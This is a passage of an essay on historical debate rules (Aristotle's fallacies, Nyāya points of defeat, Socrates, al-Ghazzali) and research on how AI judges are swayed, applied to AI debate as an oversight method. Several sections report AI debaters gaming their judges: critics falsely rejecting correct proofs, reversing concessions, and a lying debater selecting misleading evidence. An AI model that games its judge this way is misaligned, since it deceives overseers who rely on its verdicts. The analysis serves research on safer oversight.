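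She also questions whether every detail the researchers varied was irrelevant. In one of the other experiments, a debtor had run up a credit-card bill either on a spring-break holiday or while caring for her sick mother. The judges had to decide whether she had borrowed the money knowing she could not repay it. Wistrich and colleagues concede that the carer's greater sense of responsibility might bear on what she knew.

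Maroney's narrower reading still supports the relevance rule, since parading children before a court can produce a quick feeling of liking. But the judges in these experiments responded to facts in a written summary, without any speaker pleading. A real court often learns such facts anyway, by looking at the defendant or hearing evidence on another issue, so a ban on pleading doesn't keep them out. An instruction to disregard them is a different remedy with its own problems.

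### Pleading before an AI judge

An AI judge might be harder to sway with appeals to emotion. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetically the case file portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy had influenced the federal judges, but GPT-4o, like students in the same experiment, responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy. Posner and Saran also tried, without success, to prompt the model to judge more like a human.

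People who think sympathy corrupts judgment, unlike those who agree with Brennan, will count this in the model's favour. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran conclude that AI should support human judges rather than try to replicate them.

That experiment used one case and one model. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested 20 models on 500 invented criminal cases. Each model played jurors with a range of backgrounds and political views, and decided each case both with and without a statement from the defendant. In each statement, about 15 sentences long, the defendant tried to win sympathy, justify the act, express remorse or combine these aims. Wu used a legal expert's scale to score the severity of each verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

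The statement left between 68% and 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. On average, it made five models more lenient and fifteen harsher, but the largest average change in either direction was only about 0.6 points on the scale. In their written reasons, some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt and others distrusted a defendant who spoke too well, which may explain why pleading could backfire.

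A lawyer had rated the emotional force of every statement, so Wu could test whether stronger appeals worked better. Stronger appeals worked better with Gemini 3 Flash but made verdicts harsher with Claude Haiku 4.5. The match between the defendant's background and the juror's politics mattered more consistently than either emotion or remorse. One juror, played by GPT-5 Mini, explained a lenient verdict by saying "As a mother I feel deep compassion". The model had adopted its character's partiality. A debate organizer who gives an AI judge a personality for variety might also give it loyalties that a debater can appeal to.

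We can't treat every change of verdict in this experiment as a mistake. In one case, a woman was charged with concealing a murder weapon, and a simulated juror acquitted her after she said she had been protecting her family from retaliation. Her fear arouses sympathy, but it may also be a legal defence. Other changes may be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

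The averages are also a poor guide for AI debate. A defendant who pleads before an unknown model slightly hurts his case on average, but a debater trained against a single judge could learn to plead before Gemini 3 Flash or to sound restrained before Claude Haiku 4.5, much as the critics in the competition mathematics runs learned to sound harsh. The relevance rule would stop the pleading but not the restrained tone, which adds nothing irrelevant to the argument.

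### Advocates who keep to the point and still sway the judge

Even when speakers keep to the matter, a skilled one may have a large advantage over a weaker one. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured this with simulated appeals in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They used 15 real cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the appeal judges had disagreed. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. Twenty AI judge set-ups then decided the cases, each time reading the facts and one argument from each side.

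Chance decided which advocate argued for which party, so an advocate could not win more often just by getting the better cases. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of their n trials against each other, the judge's persuadability is:

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Averaged over all the pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the trials, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of its trials against the weakest.

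These advocates were already instructed to be honest, stay faithful to the facts and write no more than 300 words. A relevance rule would have removed little more, yet the choice of advocate often changed the result.

Some of this influence is desirable, since a hearing is pointless if the judge ignores good arguments. Sarra (2026), in *Legal Persuasion in the Age of AI*, distinguishes persuasion, a psychological effect on the listener, from persuasiveness, an argument's ability to withstand rational opposition. An argument can have either without the other. A win rate measures only persuasion, so Suttle and Lillis looked for signs of what produced the wins.

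The researchers found some evidence that legal content mattered. They had an advocate model argue against a copy of itself and gave one copy a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. The judges also tended to be easier to persuade in American cases than in Irish ones. The researchers assume that the models know more American law, which would help them recognize a good legal argument. This pattern would not be expected if the judges were swayed mostly by style, but the differences were significant for fewer than half of the judge set-ups.

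Other evidence points to something besides legal quality. Two law graduates compared pairs of arguments for the same side and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. Like the AI judges, both ranked GPT-5.1 highest. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it lowest. The graduates' rankings are an uncertain standard, since the two agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs. The disputed cases also have no established correct answers, so nobody can say whether the stronger advocates led the judges to better decisions.

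A judge that advocates rarely sway may still judge badly. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the least persuadable model on average, but 58% of its verdicts changed when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties. When they gave it only an argument against its initial view, it changed its verdict 82% of the time. It probably resisted the stronger advocate because it could not tell the two arguments apart. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict in fewer than a fifth of the one-sided trials, which looks more like independent judgment.

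This complicates the aim of reducing the weight a judge gives to irrelevant features (b in the formula). A change that makes a judge harder to persuade may reduce the weight it gives to evidence (a) just as much. A test of a relevance rule would need to check both that judges respond less to bad arguments and that they still respond to good ones.

### Where relevance is itself in dispute

A relevance rule works best on material that can be removed without weakening the argument, such as children brought into court, praise of the judge or a list of the speaker's public services. The cases are especially clear in mathematics, because both debaters usually agree on what would settle the question. For example, a critic's remark that the proposer is lazy can be removed.

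These rules work only if the judge enforces them and they cover the offence. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) tested whether AI models playing justices at practice hearings would challenge an advocate who behaved provocatively, and the best of them did so less than 40% of the time. The denouncing critics in the mathematics runs mostly kept to the matter, since a complaint that a proof is incomplete is relevant even when it is false.

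The rule is harder to apply to a fact that bears on several questions. If the borrower's mother needed expensive treatment, her illness makes it less likely that he had £500 to spare, so the lender might want to mention it herself. The borrower might say that the lender's three houses show she is careless with money, and that she forgot the repayment. This argument is weak, but it does bear on whether he paid. The judge has to hear the argument to rule on it, and will then know about the houses. Training under a relevance rule would reward debaters for finding such connections, so they could learn to make the same appeals to emotion and give reasons why they are relevant.

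Changing the question can also make an irrelevant fact relevant. If the borrower admits the debt and asks for more time to pay, his mother's illness may be the main thing the judge needs to know. In the forgery experiment, the father's motives were likewise irrelevant to the meaning of the statute but relevant to his sentence. A court can take up the two questions in separate stages and apply the rule to each. AI debates on broad questions, such as what advice a model should give, are not usually divided this way.

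In other disputes, the two sides disagree about what is relevant. Suttle and Lillis's advocates often relied mainly on the purpose of a law, while their AI judges tended to favour submissions that relied mainly on its wording. Lawyers have long disagreed about how much a law's purpose should count, and the answer can decide a close case. Excluding either kind of argument would decide such a case before the debate began. The same problem arises when debaters disagree about whether somebody's suffering should count in a moral question. In these debates, a rule can require speakers to state what a point is supposed to show, so that their opponents can dispute the connection.

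## Lists of forbidden tricks, from sophistical refutations to points of defeat

A relevance rule leaves the judge to decide, remark by remark, what bears on the question. Greek and Indian teachers of debate also described specific foul moves in advance. A listener who knows the list can recognize such a move, name it and explain the fault. The move then fails, or the speaker who made it loses the debate. In the loan case, if the borrower says that the whole street believes he repaid, the lender can call this an appeal to popularity, and a judge who knows the term needs no long explanation.

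### Aristotle's thirteen fallacies

In a Greek dialectical contest, the questioner tried to derive a contradiction of the answerer's thesis using only what the answerer had granted, usually with a yes or a no. Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations* sets conditions for a genuine refutation. The conclusion must contradict the thesis itself and not just its wording. It must follow necessarily from what the answerer granted, and the questioner may not assume the disputed point as a premise. The contradiction must also hold in the same respect, relation, manner and time. A sophistical refutation seems to meet these conditions but fails at least one. Aristotle also used the term for a valid argument that only appears to suit its subject.

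Aristotle listed five aims of people who argue only to win. Above all, they want to refute the opponent. Failing that, they try to show that he has said something false, then to lead him into a paradox, then to make him speak ungrammatically and, as a last resort, to make him repeat himself. They need only appear to achieve any of these. *Aristotle's Sophistical Refutations*, a modern study, explains that refutation comes first because seeming to expose a contradiction in someone's thinking brings the most glory.

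All these aims concern the opponent, but Aristotle thought that whatever makes an audience believe a point has been proved will make the answerer believe it too, so his list is also a guide to what deceives judges. Six of the fallacies depend on language and the other seven do not. The examples in the table are his, except the one for begging the question.

| Fallacy | Example |
|---|---|
| **Depending on language** | |
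| Ambiguity (a word with two meanings) | What needs to be is good, and evils need to be, so evils are good |
| Amphiboly (a phrase with two readings) | "I wish that you the enemy may capture" |
| Combination (joining words that belong apart) | A man can walk while sitting |
| Division (separating words that belong together) | Five is two and three, so five is both even and odd |
| Accent (a change of pronunciation) | The Greek for "where you lodge" resembles "you do not lodge", so a house is a negation |
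| Form of expression (similar grammar for different kinds of thing) | "Flourishing" has the same form as "cutting", so flourishing is something one does to an object |
| **Not depending on language** | |
| Accident (confusing a thing with one of its attributes) | Coriscus is different from Socrates, and Socrates is a man, so Coriscus is different from a man |
| Dropping a qualification | What does not exist is an object of opinion, so what does not exist is |
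| Ignorance of what refutation is | Two is double one but not double three, so it is both double and not double |
| Consequent (reversing an "if … then") | Rain wets the ground, so wet ground means that it has rained |
| Begging the question | He must have repaid the loan, because he owes nothing |
| False cause | Someone blames a contradiction on a premise that played no part in producing it |
| Many questions in one | "Are these things good or bad?", when some are good and some are bad |

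In the argument about evils, the questioner asks whether what needs to be is good, and the answerer, thinking of duties, says yes. Asked next whether evils need to be, he says yes again, because some evil is inevitable. The questioner concludes that evils are good. The conclusion does not follow, because "needs to be" meant "ought to be" in the first question and "is bound to be" in the second. Aristotle advises the answerer to point out a double meaning as soon as it comes up, or to correct it at the end if he missed it.

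A fallacy of combination groups words wrongly, even when no single word is ambiguous. The questioner asks whether you have the power to play the harp when you are not playing it. You say yes, and he concludes that you can play the harp while not playing it. But you granted only that, at a time when you are not playing, you have the power to play, not that you have the power to do both at once. The answerer exposes the trick by showing which words belong together.

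The fallacy of the consequent was common in court. To show that a man was an adulterer, speakers pointed out that he dressed smartly or wandered about at night. Adulterers may do both, but so do many innocent men. Aristotle compares this to concluding that a man has a fever because he is hot, when he could be hot without one. The same facts could still be weak evidence if adulterers wander about at night more often than other men do, so whether the speaker has committed a fallacy depends on how much he claims to have shown.

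Aristotle then argued that all thirteen fallacies are breaches of the definition of refutation. Someone who fully grasped the definition could do without the list. But he observed that seeing a fault at leisure is much easier than answering it quickly under questioning, and that people without practice often see the fault too late. Learning the fallacies by name is a way to practise.

### Foul fighting, and answers that miss the argument

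Aristotle compared contentious argument to unfair fighting. He called people contentious if they argue this way to win, and sophists if they do it for reputation and money, but he noted that both use the same arguments. An opponent can therefore object to an unfair argument without knowing the speaker's motive.

Aristotle also recorded how debaters adapted to such tricks. Questioners had once trapped people by asking vague questions with no definite subject. By his time this worked less well, because answerers had learned to ask what the question had to do with the original subject. But he says that people who notice an ambiguity often let it pass, because such questions are so frequent and they do not want to seem obstructive. Someone who complains about an argument but cannot say what is wrong with it also looks inexperienced.

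Some answers stop the questioner without finding the fault in his argument. In the harp example, some people replied that they had agreed only that a man can do a thing in the way he can, not in every way. Aristotle says this works against the questioner but not against his argument. He says a real solution should work against every argument with the same fault, and should not depend on what the answerer happened to grant. If the conclusion still would not follow had he granted the opposite, the reply has missed the fault. A judge could use the same two tests on a rebuttal.

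Yet Aristotle allowed answers that only seem to solve the problem. He reasoned that a contentious questioner merely appears to refute, so the answerer's task is to dispel that appearance. Where opinion is divided, he even recommended changing the terminology, which makes a position impossible to refute and is unlikely to look like a trick.

### Quibbles, false parallels and points of defeat

The *Nyāya-sūtra*, the founding text of the Nyāya school, allows tricks in disputation (*jalpa*) and wrangling (*vitaṇḍā*) but not in discussion (*vāda*). Tradition credits the text to Gotama, who described two families of trick, the quibble and the false parallel. *The Sarva-Darsana-Samgraha*, a medieval survey of Indian philosophies, defines a quibble (*chala*) as a counterargument that deliberately uses a term in an ambiguous sense. There are three kinds:

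- A quibble on a word: a man says that a boy has a *nava* blanket, meaning a new one. *Nava* also means "nine", and the opponent objects that the boy has only one blanket.
- A quibble on a generality: a man remarks that a Brahmin is likely to be learned. The opponent replies that a Brahmin who has never studied must then be learned too.
- A quibble on a figure of speech: a man says that the stands are shouting. The opponent objects that stands cannot shout, and that only the people in them can.

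A false parallel (*jāti*) copies the form of an argument without its force. For example, a speaker argues that sound is impermanent because it is produced, like a pot. The opponent replies that sound is permanent because it has no body, like space. Each side has a reason and an example, so a judge who only counts them will think the debate is tied. But the speaker's reason rests on a general rule that whatever is produced will perish. There is no such rule that whatever has no body is permanent, since pleasure has no body and soon passes.

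Gotama distinguished 24 kinds of false parallel (*jāti*). Prets (2001), in *Futile and false rejoinders*, considers quibbling plainly a trick but asks whether the *jāti* were also tricks in the early texts. Such a reply could be an honest way to test whether the first speaker's reason supports his conclusion.

The 22 points of defeat (*nigrahasthāna*) cover much more than tricks, as this grouping shows.

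| Kind of fault | Points of defeat |
|---|---|
| Changing one's case | Damaging, shifting, contradicting or abandoning one's thesis; changing the reason; changing the topic |
| Failing to make a clear case | Speaking meaninglessly, unintelligibly or incoherently; giving the steps in the wrong order; saying too little or too much; repeating oneself |
| Failing to respond | Not restating the opponent's argument; not understanding it; finding no reply; breaking off on an excuse; throwing the objection back |
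| Misjudging faults | Overlooking the opponent's fault; alleging a fault where there is none |
| Unsound doctrine or reasoning | Departing from one's own accepted doctrine; using a fallacious reason |

For example, the lender says that the borrower's story conflicts with his own bank statement, and he replies that her story conflicts with her bank statement. Even if he is right, he has not answered her objection. In *Indian Logic Part 03*, Shah calls this an implicit confession of defeat. Shah adds that finding no reply is hardly a logical matter, and that breaking off the debate on an excuse is not one at all. Counting these as defeats has a practical advantage, because a judge who cannot follow the argument can still see that a debater has fallen silent or left.

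Some Indian authors described tricks in order to stop them, but the *Carakasaṃhitā*, an early medical treatise, recommends them to physicians. A physician who faces a weak opponent before an ignorant but friendly or neutral audience should speak in long, tangled sentences, ridicule the other man and tell him to go and study for another year. Sasaki quotes this advice in *Dharmakīrti’s Vādanyāya and the History of Conceptions of Debate in Indian Logic*. A list of foul moves can serve equally well as instructions, so anyone who publishes one for AI debaters risks teaching them the tricks it forbids.

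### May defenders of the truth use tricks?

Gotama justified allowing tricks in disputation and wrangling by comparing these debates to the thorny branches that protect seedlings (*Nyāya-sūtra* 4.2.50). *Parley reason and rejoinder* (Prets 2003) explains that their purpose was to preserve the true ideas of one's own school, not to gain knowledge. The commentator Vātsyāyana accepted that such debaters want to win but ruled out debating in this way for profit, honour or reputation.

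Dharmakīrti, a seventh-century Buddhist philosopher, rejected this defence in his *Vādanyāya*, with three main arguments in Sasaki's translation. The first is that good people debate to benefit others, and disgracing an opponent benefits nobody. The second is that if protecting the truth justifies tricks, it also justifies attacking the opponent with fingernails, slaps, weapons or fire. The third is that tricks do not protect the truth, because only giving a sound proof or refuting a bad one can establish it.

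The thorns defence has some force when an honest debater faces a skilled cheat and cannot think of an answer in time. In the loan case, the lender could cancel out the borrower's irrelevant appeals with equally effective ones of her own. But the dishonest side can claim the same permission, as it can with Quintilian's defence of emotional appeals, and the advantage then goes to whoever is better at tricks.

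Dharmakīrti's comparison with violence is less convincing than his argument about proof. It shows that a good purpose cannot justify every method, but a defender of tricks could accept quibbles and still reject violence, because an opponent can answer a quibble but not a blow. The argument about proof also needs a qualification, since Gotama had claimed only that tricks protect a truth that somebody has already found. A student who wins by a quibble may keep a true belief that he would otherwise have given up, even though he has no new reason for it. But the quibble gives his opponent and the audience no reason to adopt the belief, and they may trust the student less if they notice the trick.

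Dharmakīrti also replaced the 22 points of defeat with two grounds, one for each side. The proponent loses if he fails to state a proper proof or adds things that are not part of one. The opponent loses if he misses a real fault or alleges a false one. Sasaki, in *Dharmakīrti's interpretation of nigrahasthāna (2)*, says that Dharmakīrti defined defeat from a totally new viewpoint. Motilal Banarsidass' *Vadanyaya of Dharmakirti*, a publisher's description of an English translation, presents the change as a development of the Nyāya definition, which already traced defeat to misunderstanding or failure to understand. The Nyāya philosopher Jayanta replied that the two grounds merely restated that definition, and that the 22 points had only ever been examples.

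Under Dharmakīrti's scheme, a debater can commit a fault without losing. The proponent wins by explaining the truth to others, and the opponent wins by showing a real fault and so removing a false belief. Sasaki explains that if the proponent gives a sound proof but fails to answer the opponent's false objection, nobody wins, because the proponent has left the opponent's mistake uncorrected.

This result serves some of the same purpose as the thorns, since an honest debater who is lost for an answer gets a draw and has less need of a trick. But a debater with a hopeless case might still use a confusing objection to get a draw instead of a defeat. In the competition mathematics runs, the scheme would have removed the denouncing critics' reward for rejecting a correct solution if the judge could tell that their objections were false, but the judges often could not. Dharmakīrti's two grounds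 are harder for a judge to apply than many of the 22 points, because the judge must be able to tell a sound proof from an unsound one and a real fault from an imaginary one.

Later authors looked for middle positions. According to Sasaki, the Nyāya philosopher Bhāsarvajña allowed a person free of passion to enter a hostile debate to benefit others, if somebody provoked him and he had no other way out. Bhāsarvajña wrote that the seedlings still needed thorns against savage animals such as Buddhists. Among the Jains, Akalaṅka sided with Dharmakīrti and most later authors followed him, according to *Siddhi Vinischay Tika Part 01*, but Yaśovijaya allowed unfair means in exceptional cases. The reduction to two grounds also did not settle how to score a debate. Jamtsho (2026), in *Who Deserves to Be Punished During a Formal Debate*, compares two Tibetan scholars who both built on Dharmakīrti but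 reached contrasting methods for deciding when a debater deserves defeat.

### Whether people recognize foul moves

A list is easier to enforce if it matches what people already consider unfair. In *The extended pragma-dialectical argumentation theory empirically interpreted*, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2011) report some 50 experiments on 24 types of fallacy. Participants read short dialogues and rated the last remark from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In one dialogue, a speaker says a Ford simply drives better, and the other tells him he doesn't know the first thing about cars. For comparison, participants also rated remarks that broke no rule of discussion.

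| Move | Average rating of the fallacy | Average rating of sound comparison remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening physical harm | 2.04 | 5.64 |
| Appealing to popularity | 2.77 | 5.88 |
| Attacking the speaker directly | 2.91 | 5.29 |
| Appealing to pity | 3.86 | 5.06 |
| Calling a claim false because its consequences would be unwelcome | 3.92 | 4.39 |
| "You do it too" | 4.45 | 5.29 |

People clearly objected to threats and insults. They were close to neutral about appeals to pity, which the Areopagus barred. They tended to find "you do it too" reasonable, except in a scientific discussion, although throwing an objection back was a point of defeat in India. In eight replications, including studies in Britain, Germany, Spain and Indonesia, people's judgments put direct attacks, attacks on motives and "you do it too" in the same order. In a further experiment, 56 Dutch pupils expected their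 friends and relatives to judge such remarks much as they did themselves. A speaker who expects this has a reason to avoid obviously unfair remarks.

The row about rejecting a claim because its consequences are unwelcome is the exception. This fallacy resembles a sound method, the *reductio ad absurdum*, which rejects a claim because it leads to something false. Participants rated the two similarly, and van Eemeren and colleagues found no reliable difference. Ordinary judges seldom recognized the reductio as sound or its imitation as a fallacy.

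These experiments used clear examples on neutral topics and asked people to look for unreasonableness. They also tested only some of the theory's rules for discussion, as a paper in *ISSA Proceedings 2010* points out. People can also call a move unfair and still be swayed by it. In the detective-story debates, the tactics that together swayed judges included fallacies, and few judges could name the tactic afterwards.

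Tricks are harder to recognize when they are disguised. In *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated*, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2015) compared open threats with threats that looked like advice. In an open threat, an employee who wants a promotion reminds his employer that he knows about his creative tax returns. In a disguised one, a stage manager advises an actress to wear a costume she hates, because finding another leading actress would be a nuisance. The 93 pupils rated open threats 2.81 on average and disguised ones 4.39, while sound arguments scored above 5. In a replication with 128 students and new dialogues, the ratings were 2.74 and 3.76.

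The open and disguised threats came from different conversations, so differences in content may explain part of the gap. But the same researchers had found a similar effect for insults in *The disguised 'abusive ad hominem' empirically investigated* (2012), where people objected less to a personal attack when it was phrased as a critical question about someone's expertise. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) reports that emotional framing by AI also makes people worse at detecting fallacies.

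### Whether AI models can apply the list

An AI judge could check every sentence against a list of forbidden tricks. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) argues that the usual tests of fallacy detection are misleading. A detector has to decide whether an argument is fallacious and, if so, which fallacy it commits. But the tests contain many fallacious appeals to authority, for instance, and hardly any sound ones, such as a patient citing a cardiologist about heart disease. A model can therefore score well by recognizing the form of an argument, even if it can't tell whether the argument is sound.

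Singh and colleagues generated the missing sound arguments. They used the same method to generate a comparison set that differed only in the form of argument, so that they could separate the effect of form from any oddities of machine-written text. One model wrongly flagged 16.6% of the valid arguments in CoCoLoFa, an existing test set, and 58.9% of the new ones.

Such a detector would work badly under a rule that one fault loses the debate. If an honest debater makes five sound arguments in forms that fallacies also use, and the detector's errors are independent, the chance of no false alarm is 0.411⁵, or about 1%. Training under this rule would teach debaters to stop citing experts, drawing analogies and warning of consequences, even when these were their best arguments.

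Better instructions do not easily solve the problem. *Follow My Lead* (2025) cites earlier research in which giving models the definitions of fallacies did not significantly improve detection. It instead breaks each definition into a series of yes-or-no checks. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) has models extract typical patterns from examples of fallacies, but the patterns all come from one collection of fairly simple sentences. Appeals to emotion also cause trouble. *ArgBench* (2026) describes an error in which Qwen3-32B's reasoning covered several labels for such an appeal, wavered on the right one and ended partway through discussing an irrelevant one.

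Spotting a fallacy is also different from resisting it. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, started with factual questions that a model could answer correctly. They first stated a false answer with no argument for it and dropped the cases in which the model gave in. They then presented up to three fallacious arguments for the false answer, asking the question again after each. One argument was that silicon must be the most abundant element in the Earth's crust because sand is mostly silicon dioxide. The score is the share of remaining cases in which the model still avoided the wrong answer:

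resistance after k arguments = cases not yet answered wrongly after k arguments ÷ cases that passed both screening steps

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its family, resisted three arguments based on equivocation only 29.4% of the time, and straw men 57.0% of the time. GPT-4 resisted appeals to authority 39.2% of the time on one set of questions. Averaged over all ten fallacies, resistance in the Llama family rose with model size from about 60% to 77%, and DeepSeek-V3 reached about 90% on one question set. GPT-4 was tested in mid-2025, and all these models are well behind current ones, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current judge would give in.

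The experiment also doesn't establish why judges changed their answers. Shen and colleagues gave the models that wrote the arguments invented facts as well as true ones, so a judge may have changed its answer mainly because it believed a false fact. Testing sound-looking arguments based on the same invented facts would have helped separate the effect of false facts from that of faulty reasoning. The difference matters for debate rules because fact-checking would stop false facts, while a list of fallacies would address faulty reasoning.

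### Moves that no list catches

A list of forbidden tricks that covers the whole debate can include tactics that look innocent in any single speech. The back-stabbing critics first agreed that a solution appeared correct and later declared it wrong. This resembles abandoning one's thesis, a point of defeat under the Indian rules, and a judge who knew no mathematics could catch it by comparing the two speeches. A rule against such reversals would also punish a critic that noticed a real error late, unless the rule let critics withdraw a concession and give a reason.

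The repeated complaint that a solution was "not sufficient as a proof" also has an ancient counterpart. Aristotle thought the most sophistical of all unfair tricks was to prove nothing and then state the conclusion as though one had proved it. But a critic that has found a real gap might make the same complaint, so the judge must look for the gap before treating the complaint as a trick.

Selection and arrangement are harder to put on a list of forbidden tricks. In the digit experiment of Irving and colleagues, the lying debater could reveal only true pixels, and it won by choosing misleading ones. A debater in a detective case can report accurate facts in an order that makes an innocent suspect look guilty. None of the debater's sentences contains a fallacy, and a rule against leaving things out would condemn every speech, since no speaker can mention everything. Disguised threats are also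 hard to list, because advice about consequences is often sound and the fault depends on what the speaker has the power to do.

The lists also leave out errors specific to a subject. Aristotle limited his catalogue to fallacies that can occur in any subject, because each science has its own false proofs and their number may be infinite. Only a geometer can be relied on to catch a false proof in geometry. The tidily presented wrong answers in Zhou's experiment were subject-specific errors of this kind.

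Aristotle also wrote that a sophistical refutation is a refutation only relative to some particular person. He catalogued what would deceive people of a certain kind, but not everything that might deceive the man in the street, because he thought that list would be endless. An AI debater in training only needs to find something that works on its own judge. If the judge penalizes the named fallacies, training will favour effective moves that the judge does not recognize.

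## Rules against intimidation, rank and playing to the crowd

A speaker can also win by silencing an opponent. In the loan case, suppose the borrower is the lender's landlord and reminds her before the hearing that her lease is about to run out. She doesn't bring the bank record, and the judge rules for the borrower. In the formula for the verdict, the threat removes the lender's advantage in evidence. The threat would work even with an ideal judge, who gives no weight to anything irrelevant, so rules against intimidation have to protect the opponent as well as the judge.

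### Debating as scholars and debating as kings

*The Questions of King Milinda* is a Buddhist dialogue between Milinda, a king with a reputation as a formidable debater, and a monk called Nāgasena. According to Access to Insight's *Milindapañha*, an unknown author composed it around the beginning of the Common Era, and scholars are fairly confident that Milinda was Menander, a Greek king of Bactria.

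When the king asks for another discussion, Nāgasena agrees on condition that the king debates as a scholar and not as a king. Scholars, he explains, draw distinctions and counter-distinctions until one of them is shown to be wrong and admits his mistake, and nobody gets angry. A king puts forward a point and punishes anyone who disagrees. The king promises to debate as a scholar and tells Nāgasena to speak as freely as he would to a brother, a novice or a servant. Nāgasena is soon teasing him. When the king says he has a question, and then that he has already asked it, Nāgasena replies that he has already answered it.

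This distinction differs from the one between eristic and honest inquiry, because a king may sincerely want the truth and still not hear it when nobody dares to correct him. The rule therefore helps the king too. But only he can enforce it, and Nāgasena's one safeguard is that he can decline to debate, which the lender can't do if she wants her £500 back.

### Socrates and his one witness

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, tries to overwhelm Socrates with public opinion when they disagree about whether a wrongdoer can be happy. Polus says that he can, and gives the example of Archelaus, who became ruler of Macedonia after murdering his uncle, his cousin and his seven-year-old brother. Socrates says that unjust people are always miserable.

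| What Polus does | How Socrates replies |
|---|---|
| Suggests that everyone in Athens would envy Archelaus | In court, many respectable witnesses can swear to something false |
| Describes a failed tyrant on the rack, blinded and burned alive | Polus is trying to scare him, not refuting him |
| Laughs | Laughter is a new kind of refutation |
| Tells him to ask the company | He cannot count votes, and people laughed at him last year when he had to hold one in the council |

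Socrates names some of the most eminent families in Athens and accepts that they would all side with Polus. In W.R.M. Lamb's 1925 translation, he calls refutation by reputable witnesses "quite worthless for getting at the truth". He says that he will have achieved nothing unless Polus himself becomes his one witness, and that the same is true of Polus unless he convinces Socrates.

Socrates then refutes Polus as a questioner would in a dialectical contest, using only what Polus grants. Polus thinks that suffering wrong is worse than doing it, but he grants that doing wrong is more disgraceful. He also grants that things are beautiful because they are pleasant, useful or both. By the same standard, one thing is more disgraceful than another because it is more painful, more evil or both. Wrongdoers do not feel more pain than their victims, so doing wrong must be more disgraceful because it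 is more evil. Polus accepts this, at least when Socrates puts it that way.

When the opponent is the judge, a speaker gains nothing directly from impressing the bystanders. He has to start from premises the opponent accepts, and the opponent, who has the strongest motive to find a fault, examines every step.

The rule also has a serious weakness, because an opponent can refuse to agree, as Polus accuses Socrates of doing. A borrower sued over a debt could avoid losing by refusing to accept the verdict, so the rule suits a conversation better than a court.

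An opponent can also agree to a bad argument. The philosopher Gregory Vlastos pointed out that Socrates had counted bodies as beautiful if they please people who look at them. By that standard, doing wrong might be more disgraceful than suffering it because it is more painful for others to contemplate. Socrates asks only whether doing wrong hurts the wrongdoer more than the victim, and Polus does not notice the omission.

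The rule also doesn't fully remove the crowd's influence. Later in the dialogue another speaker, Callicles, says that Polus conceded that doing wrong is more disgraceful than suffering it because he was too ashamed to say what he really thought. If Callicles is right, Polus agreed partly because other people were listening.

Socrates' contempt for witnesses makes sense for the question he was discussing, since a famous general has no special knowledge of whether Archelaus is happy. In the loan case, it would be a mistake to dismiss three people who had watched the borrower hand over the cash. Their testimony would be much stronger evidence than the opinion of three people who merely think him honest.

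In AI debate, a debater rewarded only for winning has no reason to agree with its opponent. Rewarding both debaters for agreeing would bring back the danger Irving and colleagues saw in rewarding both sides, since the two could agree on something false.

### Private debate and good manners

Muslim scholars often debated before rulers who could give them posts. The theologian al-Ghazzali (d. 1111) made his name at the court of the vizier Niẓām al-Mulk. In *The Book of Knowledge*, the first part of his *Revival of the Religious Sciences*, he complains that scholars took up whatever subject the powerful enjoyed hearing about. He sets eight conditions for debate that seeks the truth, several of which concern what to debate and when. For example, people should attend to more urgent duties first and discuss real or likely cases instead of spectacular ones.

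His fifth condition is that scholars should debate in private rather than before celebrities and sultans. He argues that privacy helps people think clearly, and that an audience forces each speaker to defend himself whether he is right or wrong. He describes scholars who sit alone with a colleague for a long time without discussing anything, then start a dispute as soon as someone else walks in.

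Other conditions make it easier to admit a mistake. A debater should be free to disagree with the founder of his legal school, since otherwise he could not accept an objection he knew was right. He should look for the truth as he would for a lost object, and be grateful to whoever finds it. When a woman corrected the caliph ʿUmar in front of an assembly, he said that she was right and he was wrong. A debater should also choose opponents he expects to learn from, and al-Ghazzali accuses his contemporaries of preferring weaker ones they could confuse.

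Al-Ghazzali also says that a debater must let his opponent drop one argument and take up another. Under the Indian points of defeat, a debater who changes his reason loses. The Indian rule makes it harder to escape refutation by repeatedly changing arguments, but it also punishes a speaker who has thought of a better one. Al-Ghazzali's rule is better suited to people working on a question together, and the Indian rule to people trying to beat each other.

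He then describes how debaters behave when they want to win. They fight over who sits nearest the centre of the hall. They ask about a visiting rival's early life and physical blemishes, to bring up if they start to lose. They resent anyone who nods while the other man is speaking. They boast of their learning, sometimes from arrogance and sometimes because it makes their words more convincing.

Al-Ghazzali grants the objection that ambition keeps scholarship alive, and compares ambition to the games that attract boys to school. But he replies that a good result does not make the motive admirable or save the ambitious man. The objection is stronger for judged debate than al-Ghazzali allows, because a judge has less reason to care about the debater's soul. Rivalry can make speakers look harder for evidence, as it did with debaters in some of the AI experiments.

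Privacy also has a drawback, because outsiders cannot see whether one side bullied the other. It is of limited use in AI debate because the verdict is the reward, so AI debaters always argue before someone with the power to reward them. Al-Ghazzali wanted scholars to avoid that situation.

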